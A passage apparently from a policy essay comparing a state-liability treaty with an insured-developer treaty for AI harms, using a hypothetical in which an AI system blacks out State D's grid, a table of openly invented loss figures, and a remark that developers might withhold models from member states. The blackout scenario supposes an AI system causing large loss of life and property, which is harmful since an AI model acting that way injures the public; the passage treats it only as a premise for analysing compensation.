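To compare the two roughly, suppose an AI system blacks out State D's grid and D can show which system did it. The blackout causes $3 billion of loss, of which $400 million is for deaths and injuries, $300 million for wrecked equipment and $2.3 billion for lost business.

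| Invented figures, $ million | State liability model | Insured developer model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that the treaty covers | 700 | 3,000 |
| Likely payment if D or its victims claim | 350 (half, as for Cosmos 954) | 2,400 (80 per cent proved) |
| Chance that they claim | 10% | Nearly certain |
| Expected payment, if the treaty is in force | 35 | About 2,400 |

On these figures, the second treaty would be worth more to D's victims even if it had only a 2 per cent chance of taking effect and the first were certain to take effect. This is largely because D is unlikely to claim under the first treaty. If D were certain to claim, the second treaty would need about a 15 per cent chance of taking effect to be worth more.

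Developers could also respond to the second treaty by keeping their best models out of the member states. Tanker owners once made a similar threat against the United States and little came of it, but a government that depended on a foreign model for its hospitals or defence might not want to risk losing access.
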